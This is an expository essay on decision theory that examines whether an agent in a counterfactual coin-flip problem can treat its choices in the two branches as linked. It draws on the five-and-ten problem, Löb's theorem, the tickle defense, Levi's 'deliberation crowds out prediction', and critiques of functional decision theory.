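When Leong granted the critic's point, he was thinking of an agent that understands its decision mechanism well enough to know that it will act the same way in both branches, but can't tell from this, before it decides, which act that will be. Leong thought such an agent could reasonably conclude that the prediction depends on its choice, and therefore that paying gets it the $10,000.

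Each piece of self-knowledge rules out some of the four combinations of choices:

| What the agent knows before it decides | Combinations left (*h*, *t*) | Options left on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its algorithm | (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | Pay or refuse, with *t* unknown |
| Its choices match | (1, 1), (0, 0) | Pay for $9,900, or refuse for $0 |
| It will pay on heads | (1, 1), (1, 0) | Pay |
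| Its choices match and it will pay | (1, 1) | Pay |

Only an agent in the second row has two options and a definite payoff for each.

People often know that two things are equal without knowing what they are. For example, they can see that 4,817 × 962 equals 962 × 4,817 before working out either product. Similarly, an agent that reads its own program may see at a glance that the coin can't affect its answer, but it has to run the program to find the answer.

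This kind of knowledge is also enough to justify paying for an evidential decision theorist. If the agent is certain that its choices match, the probability that it would have paid on tails is 1 given that it pays on heads, and 0 given that it refuses. The difference is 1, far above the 0.01 that justifies paying. This holds however likely the agent thinks it is to pay, as long as it gives some probability to both paying and refusing.

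It is harder for the agent to remain ignorant of its algorithm's output. Suppose it also knows that it always takes the option with the higher payoff. It can work out that paying is worth $9,900 more than refusing, and therefore that it will pay. For a person, this may just be making up their mind. But an agent that reasons about its own program in formal logic can reach the wrong decision this way.

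### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the danger with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money, so it should take the ten. To compare its options, it has to work out what would happen if it took each bill.

If an agent is certain that it won't take the five, it can't calculate the probability of an outcome given that it does. This equals the probability that both happen, divided by the probability that it takes the five. Both probabilities are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined.

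Using logic instead of probability creates a different problem. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so an agent that will not take the ten can truthfully say "if I take the ten, I get nothing".

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that must choose between $5 and $10, and that knows both its own program and the program that pays it. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, given enough time, it does find such a proof and takes the $5.

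The explanation uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. The theorem concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". The argument then runs as follows:

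1. Suppose S is provable. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the five.
2. It receives $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the ten, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by the same reasoning.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

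The agent makes no logical mistake. S is true, but the part about taking the ten is true only because the agent never takes it. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, and thinking for longer does not help the agent avoid it.

An agent in the coin-flip problem could still get nothing even if it can prove that its choices on heads and tails match. Suppose it refuses if it finds a proof that refusing is better, and pays otherwise. Let S now be "if I refuse, I get $0, and if I pay, I lose $100". If S is provable, the agent refuses. Because its choices match, it would also have refused on tails, so it gets $0. The claim about paying is vacuously true because the agent doesn't pay. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and the agent refuses on both sides and gets nothing.

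Having the agent accept the first comparison it proves, starting with the shortest proofs, doesn't reliably fix the problem. The agent would take the ten in the simple version, where the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the payment program becomes more complicated. If someone replaces that program with one that pays the same but is harder to analyze, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

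Adding uncertainty about the agent's hardware makes the probabilities well defined, but not necessarily sensible. In another example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, and other bad things will probably follow. An agent that always goes left for this reason does so without learning where the right path leads.

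The agent could instead try each option at random now and then. This often works, as long as the agent can't tell when it is about to experiment. But random acts only show what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Suppose it plays the coin-flip game many times and occasionally refuses at random on heads. Each random refusal saves it $100 and doesn't change what it would have done on tails, so an agent that learned only from these experiments would conclude that it should refuse.

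Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-searching algorithm that does better. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an option that provably leads to each, and takes the first one it finds. It can still go wrong when it evaluates another, very simple program. If a program always chooses Low, it provably never chooses Medium, so "if it chooses Medium, the best outcome follows" is also provable. The algorithm may then recommend Medium when High is the best choice.

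An algorithm with a consistent proof system can never prove in advance that it will reject a particular option when making its own choice. If it could prove that it would not choose Medium, it could also prove that Medium leads to the best outcome, and it would choose Medium after all.

We can apply this method to single acts in the coin flip, for an agent whose program ignores the coin. The agent first looks for an act that provably yields $10,000. It finds none, because getting $10,000 would require its choices to differ. It then finds a proof that paying yields $9,900, and pays. As Leong's condition requires, the agent can prove that its choices match but can't prove which choice it will make. However, it also has to tell whether a proof of any length exists, which no real computer can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein offer the method as a definition of a good choice, not as a program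 to run.

### Whether deliberation excludes self-prediction

Philosophers have debated whether an agent can have a degree of belief, or credence, about which option it will take while it is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of decision should not include such credences. Isaac Levi later defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) argues from betting. Suppose the agent on heads would rather pay than refuse, and someone offers it a ticket worth $10 if it pays. It can buy the ticket at any price below $10, then pay and make a profit. If we measure its credence by the prices it would accept, as we normally do, it must be certain that it will pay. But then refusing is not a serious possibility for it, and so in Levi's view not an option. Rules for rational choice would have nothing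 left to rule out. Levi concludes that an agent shouldn't use credences about its own options to evaluate them. It could have such credences without contradicting itself, but he thinks they would be useless.

Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that the offer of a bet can change what someone will do, so bets of this kind are a poor measure of belief. James Joyce likewise thought that credences about one's own acts were hard to measure but not incoherent. Alan Hájek rejects Levi's thesis too, and in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) he suggests many theoretical uses for these credences.

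Joyce also argued that deliberation requires self-prediction. As an option comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on that option. This confidence is not wishful thinking, because it tends to make itself true. Joyce agreed that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But an agent can avoid this reasoning and still assign probabilities to its acts, as long as it doesn't use an act's probability to calculate that act's value.

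In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova takes a position between the two sides, using an example from Berislav Marušić. Someone who has kept only 30% of their exercise resolutions is deciding whether to train for a marathon. Someone else trains reliably but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. The first person shouldn't think of their training as a lottery, though, because sticking to it is up to them. Their record can still help them plan how to do it, just as a smoker who wants to quit should know how often others fail.

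*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the weaker thesis that a free agent's choice is not always predictable from full information about the agent and its situation, even if the agent doesn't choose at random. A simple example is an agent that does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. As *Embedded Agency* points out, no predictor could tell such an agent its prediction and still be accurate. The predictor in the coin-flip problem avoids this difficulty by keeping the envelope sealed until the agent has chosen. An agent that tries to calculate its own output in advance can't avoid it, because it learns the prediction as soon as it makes it.

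Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of the dispute over whether agents can have credences about their present choices is about words. Frank Ramsey's model, which measures belief through betting, has no room for such credences. Joyce's model has room for them because he counts a developing intention as partly a belief about what one will do. Liu and Price also show that someone could easily add these credences to Ramsey's model, for instance by borrowing them from a digital assistant that knows the person's habits. They think Joyce and Levi's side agree on a more important point, that an agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do while it is deliberating. Joyce calls this evidential autonomy.

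Even if Levi is right, the agent in the coin flip can know that its choices match, because "If I pay now, I would have paid on tails" isn't a prediction of whether the agent will pay. Ramsey thought it was clearly possible to have a degree of belief in p given q without having a definite degree of belief in q. So Levi's thesis allows the part of Leong's condition about equality and supports the part about not knowing the output.

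It also makes one form of causal reasoning harder. The causal theorist usually calculates using a probability that the agent would have paid on tails. But if the agent knows that *h* equals *t* and has no credence about *h*, it can't have a credence about *t* either. The causal theorist would then have to rely on the dominance argument, which doesn't use probabilities.

Levi thought his thesis undermined Newcomb's problem. People usually describe the predictor's accuracy as the probability of a choice given the prediction. To get the probability of a prediction given the choice, the agent also needs probabilities for the predictions, and these imply probabilities for its own choices. The coin-flip agent doesn't need this calculation if it can tell from its program that its choices in the two branches match.

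Evidential autonomy is more awkward to apply, because Joyce restricts it to acts the agent is currently deliberating about. On heads, the agent is deciding about *h*, so it may ignore its long record of paying as evidence about *h*. It is not facing the tails choice, so it seems it should treat the same record as evidence about *t*. But if it knows that *h* and *t* are equal, it can't ignore the record for one and use it for the other.

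### The tickle defense

Self-knowledge can also weaken the link between the two choices. In the earlier case of the cat parasite, a person who had noticed the desire for a cat learned nothing more about infection by acting on it. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defense, because the common cause supposedly produces a noticeable urge, or "tickle". In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger credits it to Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells, who wanted to show that evidential decision theory could accommodate causal concerns.

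The defense suggests that an agent that knows itself very well should refuse to pay in the coin flip case. Suppose a single rule, either "pay" or "refuse", governs the agent's choice on both sides of the coin. Before choosing, the agent gives probability *r* to its rule being "pay". On each side there is a 1% chance that it slips and does the opposite of its rule, independently of the other side. Its choices match if it follows its rule on both sides or slips on both, which has probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%, whatever *r* is.

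The agent's choice on heads is evidence about its rule:

P(rule is "pay" | it pays) = 0.99*r* / [0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*)]

P(rule is "pay" | it refuses) = 0.01*r* / [0.01*r* + 0.99(1 − *r*)]

An agent would pay on tails 99% of the time if its rule is "pay" and 1% of the time if its rule is "refuse". To find how much more likely the agent is to pay on tails if it pays on heads than if it refuses on heads, we subtract the second probability from the first and multiply the difference by 0.98.

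| *r* | Probability of rule "pay" if it pays | Probability of rule "pay" if it refuses | Evidential difference | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.96 | $9,504 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.49 | $4,799 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 0.99 | 0.0096 | −$4 |

When *r* is 0.5, the agent's choice nearly settles which rule it has. When *r* is 0.99, a refusal is just as likely to be a slip as a sign of the rule "refuse". When *r* is 0.9999, a refusal is almost certainly a slip, and the agent would probably have paid on tails anyway. Paying then raises the expected reward by only about $96 and costs $100, so the evidential decision theorist refuses. By symmetry, it also refuses if it is just as sure that it has the rule "refuse", but it pays if it is unsure of its rule.

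A functional decision theorist calculates the effect of changing the rule itself, rather than what a payment would reveal about the rule. Changing it from "refuse" to "pay" raises the chance of payment on tails from 0.01 to 0.99, a difference of 0.98 at every value of *r*. It also makes the agent 98 percentage points more likely to pay on heads, at an expected cost of $98. The rule "pay" is therefore better by $9,702, however sure the agent is that it already follows that rule.

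The evidential and functional theorists both see a link between the two choices because one rule governs both. If the agent learns which rule it is, the link weakens for the evidential theorist, because the act then provides less new evidence about the rule, but stays the same for the functional theorist. The agent's choices match about 98% of the time in every row, so we can't judge the strength of the evidential link from how often they match.

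If the agent never slips, the evidential difference is 1 for every value of *r* strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent's confidence doesn't gradually weaken the link. When *r* is exactly 1, refusing has probability zero, so the difference is undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem.

The tickle defense also doesn't guarantee that evidential theorists will agree with causal ones. According to *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, deliberation might remove every correlation that isn't causal and still fail to settle on the right act. The two theories are sure to agree only if one act dominates the others. In the coin flip, refusing dominates paying by the causal theorist's standard, so a fully successful tickle defense would lead an evidential theorist to refuse.

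### What changes when the agent changes its mind

An agent that refuses because it is almost sure it would pay has reached that decision by reasoning, yet it calculates as if a refusal were almost certainly a slip. If the reasoning came from its rule, the agent was wrong to be so sure that the rule was "pay". It should lower *r*, and paying will then look better again.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, asks which of an agent's other beliefs should stay fixed as it changes its mind about what it will do. In what he calls free updating, the agent holds fixed its probabilities for background facts given each act. In constrained updating, it holds fixed its probabilities for each act given the background facts.

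Joyce compares free and constrained updating in a version of Murder Lesion, the case in which a lesion makes people both more inclined to shoot and more likely to miss. In this version, 30% of people have the lesion, and 70% of them shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Shooting is worth −10 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0. A causal decision theorist initially favors shooting, but as they become more confident that they will shoot, they also become more confident that they have the lesion. Deliberation settles when they think the lesion is 50% likely, because both acts then have an expected value of 0. At that point, the agent is 60% likely to shoot under free updating and 40% likely under constrained updating. Joyce leans toward constrained updating, which suits an agent that sees its acts as partly caused by the background facts, but he has no decisive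 argument for it.

Suppose the coin-flip agent starts with *r* at 0.9999 and then becomes convinced that it will refuse. With free updating, it still thinks its rule is 99% likely to be "pay", so it thinks it is slipping. With constrained updating, it keeps the chance of a slip at 1% and concludes that its rule is probably "refuse". Moving from certainty about one rule to certainty about the other changes the probability of payment on tails by 0.98, the same figure the functional theorist gets.

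Constrained updating also removes the conflict between evidential autonomy and the agent's record. An agent that is free to revise its view of what it will do on heads must revise its view of what it would have done on tails to match. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, similarly argues that in ordinary cases, deliberating agents' beliefs about their acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that those beliefs can create evidence strong enough to outweigh earlier correlations.

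Even so, a causal decision theorist would not treat the 0.98 figure as a reason to pay. At each stage of deliberation, they hold the current probability of payment on tails fixed, so refusing is better by $100. They end up almost certain that they will refuse and that they would have refused on tails.

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* explains why this wouldn't trouble a causal theorist. An agent must take one of two boxes that contain the same amount of money. Yesterday, an accurate predictor put $100 in each box if it expected the agent to take the left one, and $10 in each if it expected the agent to take the right one. The more the agent leans toward the left box, the more confident it should be that each box contains $100. Evidential decision theorists would pay as much as $90 to take the left box, but a friend who could see inside both boxes would consider this a waste of money.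 Gallow thinks the agent controls what it should believe about the money but mistakes this for control over the money itself. In the coin flip, he could say the same about what the agent believes is in the envelope.

A functional theorist would reject this diagnosis for both cases, because the predictions depend on the output of the agent's algorithm. So the disagreement persists even when everyone agrees on how the agent's beliefs change.

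### Correlations that self-knowledge doesn't remove

Bas van Fraassen described a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which knowing oneself is not enough to remove the correlation. As *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* explains, each prisoner may fail to carry out a choice, and a slip by one is highly correlated with a slip by the other, though neither causes the other. The slips don't come from the prisoners' beliefs, desires or deliberation, so knowing about those doesn't remove the correlation.

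The same change has a large effect in the coin-flip example. Suppose the agent is certain that its rule is "pay" and still slips 1% of the time on each side, but 80% of the slips on one side coincide with a slip on the other. A refusal on heads is then strong evidence of a refusal on tails. The evidential difference is about 0.80, compared with zero if the slips were independent. The evidential theorist would pay, but only because a slip on one side is evidence of a slip on the other. The functional theorist still calculates a difference of 0.98 from changing the rule, and gives the correlation between slips no weight.

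Soares and Fallenstein give another case that the tickle defense does not cover. It works like XOR Blackmail, with a company scandal in place of the termites. An artificial agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher sends the agent a message asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent would pay.

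When the agent receives the message, it knows that there is a scandal if and only if it refuses to pay, without needing to know whether there is a scandal or whether it will refuse. This puts it in much the same position as Leong's agent, with the absence of a scandal taking the place of payment on tails. Although paying seems to save it $50 million, an agent disposed to pay loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is one, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. An agent disposed to refuse loses only $0.6 million on average, because the researcher's message has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

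So Leong's condition is not enough in general. An agent can know that its choice matches some other fact, without knowing what it will choose, and still have no good reason to act as if it could change that fact. In the blackmail case, the choice matches the fact because the researcher sends the message only when the two match. If the agent's algorithm returned a different answer, the message would not have arrived. In the coin flip, the choices match because the same calculation produces both.

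### Erasing self-knowledge

Before he conceded the point, Leong argued for erasing an agent's self-knowledge because an agent that knew it always maximized its payoff would have only one alternative left. This is a good reason to erase knowledge of the output, since the five-and-ten problem shows how badly an agent can reason about options it knows it will reject. But it is not a reason to erase the agent's knowledge that its choices in the two branches match, because an agent that knows only this still has two alternatives.

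In the example with slips, the narrower erasure makes the agent forget how sure it is of its rule but not that one rule governs both sides. This restores the link that self-knowledge had weakened. An evidential theorist then pays for any value of *r* between about 0.0001 and 0.9999, so the value it uses instead matters little. If the agent also forgets that one rule governs both sides, and treats the two choices as unrelated, the evidential difference falls to zero and it refuses to pay.

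Leong could reply that knowing the choices match sometimes reveals the output. If the agent knew it would have paid on tails, it could infer that it will pay on heads. But erasing its knowledge of the tails choice would then be enough to prevent this inference.

Leong could also distinguish facts about every algorithm from facts about the agent's own. Any deterministic algorithm gives the same answer when it receives the same input twice, so an agent can know that its choice matches an exact copy's without examining its own program. But it has to examine the program to know that the program ignores the coin. This distinction fits Leong's original post, which accepted that an agent has a selfish reason to cooperate with a clone but denied that its choice was linked to that of a self who sees the coin land the other way.

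The distinction is clear enough, but it gives the agent no reason to ignore what it learns from its program. If the program's output doesn't depend on the coin, the agent can't refuse on heads and pay on tails. Erasing this fact makes that impossible combination look available, and an agent that evaluates single acts by their payoff on heads then gives up $9,900 to save $100. Leong's later condition avoids this by letting the agent know that its choices match but not what the output is.

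However, the blackmailed agent too could erase its knowledge of its output and still know that there is a scandal if and only if it refuses. To treat the two cases differently, an agent has to know why the match holds. In the coin flip, that means knowing something about how it decides, which is the kind of knowledge Leong first proposed to erase.

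## How alike the two branches must be

Leong accepted that an agent could pay because it knows its choices match, and he proposed changing the problem to block this reasoning. The predictor would still ask for $100 on heads, but would ask for $200 on tails. A consistent agent can be willing to pay $100 but not $200, so an agent that knows it is consistent and would pay on heads can't conclude that it would also pay on tails. Leong suspected that the agent would then have to consider whole strategies, which is what he had wanted the original problem to show.

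### Raising the price on tails

Let *C* be the price on tails. The payoffs are then:

Payoff on heads = −100*h* + 10,000*t*

Payoff on tails = −*Ct* + 10,000*h*

On heads, the evidential condition is the same as before, so the difference only has to exceed 0.01. On tails, the agent should pay if:

P(*h* = 1 | *t* = 1) − P(*h* = 1 | *t* = 0) > *C* / 10,000

If the price is $100 on heads and $200 on tails, the difference on tails only has to exceed 0.02. Suppose the agent pays any price up to some limit but isn't sure what its limit is. It thinks the limit has a 30% chance of being below $100, a 10% chance of being between $100 and $200, and a 60% chance of being above $200. If it pays on heads, there is a 6 in 7 chance that it would have paid on tails, and if it refuses on heads, it would certainly have refused on tails. If it pays on tails, it would certainly have paid on heads, and if it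 refuses on tails, there is still a 1 in 4 chance that it would have paid on heads. The differences are about 0.86 on heads and 0.75 on tails, so it should pay on both. Leong is right that the agent's choices might not match, but it doesn't need to be certain that they match in order to pay.

At a price of $9,950, the difference on tails must exceed 0.995 for the agent to pay. Paying in both branches is still better than refusing in both, since it leaves the agent with $9,900 on heads and $50 on tails. But if the difference is only 0.99, paying on tails raises the expected reward by $9,900 and costs $9,950, so the agent refuses. On heads, the agent can work out that it would have refused on tails whatever it does now, so it refuses on heads too and gets nothing in either branch.

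Whether a functional theorist pays also depends on why the link is imperfect. The earlier agent has one rule for both sides and slips 1% of the time. Its evidential difference is never more than about 0.96, so an evidential theorist refuses at $9,950. A functional theorist compares the rules "pay" and "refuse". Switching to "pay" raises the chance of getting $10,000 and the chance of paying $9,950 by 0.98 each, so it is worth $49 and the functional theorist pays. If the agent never slips, but there is a 1% chance that its algorithm handles the two sides separately, paying on tails costs the full $9,950 and brings an expected $9,900. The functional theorist then refuses too.

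No link between the branches makes it worth paying $20,000 for a $10,000 reward, because the difference would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. Since the agent would refuse on tails, *t* is 0, and paying on heads costs $100 on heads and earns $10,000 on tails, which is counterfactual mugging with heads and tails swapped.

| Price on tails | Difference needed on tails | Payoffs for paying on both (heads, tails) | Best policy by value before the flip |
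|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.02 | $9,900, $9,800 | Pay on both |
| $9,950 | 0.995 | $9,900, $50 | Pay on both |
| $20,000 | 2 (impossible) | $9,900, −$10,000 | Pay on heads only |

Leong's repair works best at prices just below the reward. If the difference on tails is *d*, he needs a price between $10,000*d* and $10,000, so with a difference of 0.9, any price between $9,000 and $10,000 works. At such a price, an agent that relies on the link to evaluate single acts gets nothing, while one that plans for both branches profits however the coin lands. If the link is perfect, no such price exists.

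### One algorithm with two inputs

Even when the prices are equal, the algorithm may respond differently to its two inputs. Schwarz raises a general version of this worry in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose the theory recommends one act for one problem and a different act for another. Schwarz asks whether we can hold its recommendation for the second problem fixed when we imagine it giving a different recommendation for the first. If we can, the agent on heads can hold *t* fixed and refuse. Otherwise, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because a different act is advantageous in another kind of problem.

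Schwarz also describes a person who would be miserable if they had children and is deciding whether to have them. The person has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the person would probably not exist, so Schwarz thinks the theory tells them to have children. One reader objected that the father's choice must have been different, because the father's existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that he had assumed only that the person has reason to believe the choices were the same. People therefore have to agree on which differences between two situations matter before they can apply the theory.

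Whether the choices on heads and tails are linked seems to depend on how an algorithm reaches its outputs, not just on what it returns for each input. For example, a program with the single line "pay" computes the same mathematical function as a program with two lines, "on heads, pay" and "on tails, pay", because both return the same output for every input. But changing the only line of the first program changes both choices, while changing the "heads" line of the second changes only the heads choice.

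Shared source code is therefore not enough for a link. The numbered copies also shared their code, and they needed to choose differently. Shared code may not be necessary either. In the comments on his post, Schwarz discusses three pilots who fly a plane by majority vote. They aren't clones, but they all know they are reasoning from the same data. Normally they should fly on, but if something has gone wrong with one of them, they should divert. One pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree with each other, which would suggest that something has gone wrong. Causal decision theory therefore seems to tell each pilot to vote to divert. Schwarz, who usually defends causal decision theory, calls this perplexing at first glance.

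A better basis for linking the two choices is that the differences between their inputs don't matter to the decision. The colored rooms made this idea plausible, and a commenter in the forum discussion of the essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) gives a more exact argument. Applied to the coin, the argument starts with a complete record of the steps by which the program decided to pay on heads. We then swap "heads" and "tails" throughout the record. If each step still follows the program's rules, the new record shows the program paying on tails.

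This works only if the program treats the two words symmetrically. If it contains the line "on tails, refuse", the swap produces a line that isn't in the program. The proof also fails if the prices are unequal, because the swap must then exchange $100 and $200, which turns a correct step such as "10,000 − 100 = 9,900" into the false "10,000 − 200 = 9,900". Leong's repair therefore blocks this proof that the choices match. However, an agent that redoes the arithmetic may still find that $200 is worth paying for $10,000, and then its choices match anyway.

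Programs can also be linked because they predict each other. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) applies the theorem behind the five-and-ten problem to a prisoner's dilemma between programs. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If "both cooperate" is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates, so the statement is true. This implication can itself be proved, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and both programs cooperate even if their code differs.

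Someone could build an agent for the coin flip in the same way. It would pay on either side if and only if the price was below $10,000 and it could prove that it would have paid on the other side. By the same argument, it would pay on both sides at $200, and even at $9,950. The builder's rule links this agent's choices, but an agent without the rule can't assume that its own choices depend on each other in this way.

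### Whether there is a fact about sameness

Functional decision theory takes account of a correlation only if it comes from a shared algorithm or something close to one. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about when two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If a minus sign marks positive numbers in that country, the two machines run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. In MacAskill's view, nothing about the machines determines which description is right.

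Most accounts of physical computation also allow one process to run many algorithms at once. MacAskill suggests that some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. If so, imagining a different output from the algorithm would mean imagining a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with the choice.

He also objects that functional decision theory's recommendations change abruptly. Consider a simple physical cause, like the smoking lesion, that affects both what people choose in Newcomb's problem and whether the box contains money. Under functional decision theory, one should take both boxes. We can then make the cause more complicated, one small step at a time, until it becomes a predictor that models the agent. At some step, the recommendation must switch to taking one box, although hardly anything has changed. The theory would also recommend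 taking both boxes with many predictors, which is the wrong result for someone who wants to take one box. For example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and still do better than chance.

The calculator problem is less serious for the link between the two branches than for the link between the agent and the predictor. The same agent decides in both branches, so we don't have to interpret a foreign notation. But we still have to choose whether to count the coin's result as part of the agent's input, and the agent's behavior may fit either description.

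A commenter on the 2026 essay suggests testing whether the calculators run the same algorithm by asking if knowing one output would help you work out the other. By this test they do, since the sign convention is easy to undo. The test is of little use for programs so simple that we already know their outputs. But the commenter thinks it only has to identify other instances of oneself, and an agent that is still deciding doesn't yet know its own output.

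The essay argues that this sort of test counts too many connections. If a gene makes people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene, learning what your algorithm returns gives you evidence about the gene and therefore about the prediction. A functional theorist isn't supposed to count that connection. The commenter answers that the test relies on deduction, not statistical correlation. The agent supposes that its source code returns "cooperate" on its actual input and considers what else it can prove. It can't prove anything about a gene that way, but it may be able to prove that its twin cooperates.

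This answer works within limits, but deduction can cause problems of its own, as the five-and-ten problem shows. In a comment on MacAskill's post, abramdemski points out that evidential decision theory also has trouble when an agent can prove too much about its own actions. He says that functional decision theory was partly meant to be vague, as an umbrella term for several related theories. That helps explain why it lacks a criterion, but an agent in the coin flip still needs one to decide whether the two branches count as instances of the same decision.

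Another reply to the essay is that an agent could assign a probability to its two choices being linked, rather than treating sameness as certain or impossible. Under equal prices, even a 2% chance of a perfect link is worth an expected $200 on heads, which is more than the $100 price, so the agent doesn't need a precise criterion for sameness. If the price were $9,950, it would need to be more than 99.5% sure of the link. MacAskill could answer that the agent has nothing to assign a probability to if there is no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm.

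A participant in the early discussions of Dai's updateless theory illustrated the difficulty with programs that describe whole decision problems. One program for the coin flip could use the agent's decision procedure for both the choice and the prediction. Another could use the procedure for the choice and a fixed, accurate copy of it for the prediction. The two programs give the same payoff for the agent's actual choice, but different payoffs if it had chosen otherwise. Someone replied that this only shows that the problem is underspecified. The first participant answered that all the physical facts are specified, and that a decision theory should work out what would follow from a different choice.

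### Believing in a link to make it true

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory instead uses the idea of a linking, which is a restriction on the pairs of decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike". A linking is self-confirming if both agents, by believing it, reach decisions that make it true. The two agents can be the one on heads and the one on tails, with an equal price of $100.

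If both agents believe their choices will match, both pay, so the belief is true. If both believe their choices will differ, each expects to lose $100 by paying and to get $10,000 by refusing. Both therefore refuse, so their choices match and the belief is false. Armstrong notes that causal decision theorists also accept something like a self-confirming linking, because they believe the other agent will choose as if their decisions were independent. Two agents who believe this will both refuse, as each expected.

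So at least two beliefs about the other branch can be self-confirming, one leading to $9,900 and the other to nothing. An agent following Armstrong's theory looks for self-confirming linkings and accepts them as premises, provided the other agent would do the same. It then chooses the best action given those premises.

When the prices on heads and tails differ, the agent's belief that its two choices match can be false. At any tails price below $10,000, this belief leads the agent to pay on both sides, so the choices do match. At $20,000, it leads the agent to pay on heads and refuse on tails, so the belief is false.

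Armstrong gives an example in which agents decide alike only if they don't assume they will. In his version of the Sleeping Beauty ticket sale, where a winning ticket pays £1, each waking agent has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket enough to value it at 5 pence more. If the price is below two-thirds of a pound, or more than 5 pence above that, agents who believe they will decide alike do so. At prices in between, agents with this belief buy only if they like the ticket, so their decisions may differ. Without the belief, neither would buy, so their decisions would match.

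Armstrong compares accepting a linking to taking a magical brand that forces everyone who bears it to cooperate with each other. A causal decision theorist who is already separated from the others has no reason to take the brand. But if the agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want them all to take it. In the coin flip, the agent before the toss is in the ancestor's position, so it would want to accept the linking in both branches.

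An agent that first considers the problem on heads is in a harder position. If it accepts the belief that its choices in the two branches match, but on tails would have assumed they were independent, it pays $100 and gets nothing. Accepting the belief is worthwhile only if the agent would also have accepted it on tails, so the agent has to ask whether the two acceptances are linked. This is the original problem again, with adopting a belief in place of paying. An agent can choose a link before the flip, or be the kind of agent that accepts such links on both sides, but it can't create one by what it does on heads alone.

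Armstrong claims only that agents who follow his theory can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of choice. He also says that agents who aren't alike may disagree about who should get most of the gains, which turns the decision into a negotiation.

The 2026 essay describes a paradox that arises if the link depends on the agent's choice. Suppose your twin was psychologically identical to you until you both faced a prisoner's dilemma, and your twin defects. If you defect too, the two of you seem to be running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should defect. A defender of the link can object that this argument holds the twin's choice fixed while varying yours. If the two choices are linked, supposing that you cooperate means supposing that your twin does too. This objection avoids the loop but doesn't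 show whether the choices are linked.

### Observing both choices

It is also hard to find out whether someone's choices match. The coin lands on only one side, so we never see what they would have done on the other. The predictor's envelope contains a prediction of that choice, but we can rely on it only if we already trust the predictor.

Testing many people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 90% of the people who see heads pay, and so do 90% of those who see tails. The same people might pay on both sides, in which case the evidential difference is 1. But perhaps 80% would pay on both sides, 10% only on heads and 10% only on tails. Someone who would pay on heads then has an 89% chance of paying on tails, while someone who would refuse on heads is certain to pay on tails. The difference is now about −0.11, although both groups still pay 90% of the time.

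Experimental economists often use the strategy method to collect choices they would otherwise miss. They ask each participant what they would do in every situation that might arise, then carry out the choice for the one that does. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace the idea to Reinhard Selten, who introduced a more elaborate version in 1967. The paper also describes a game in which one player could either end the game or let a second player choose how to divide the money. Only 5 of the 66 first players let the second player choose. The strategy method gave the experimenters 66 responses instead of the five they would have collected by waiting for participants to reach that point.

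According to standard game theory, people should make the same choices whether they decide in advance what to do in each possible situation (the strategy method) or learn what has happened before they choose (the direct-response method). Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. Every treatment effect that experimenters found with the strategy method also appeared with direct responses.

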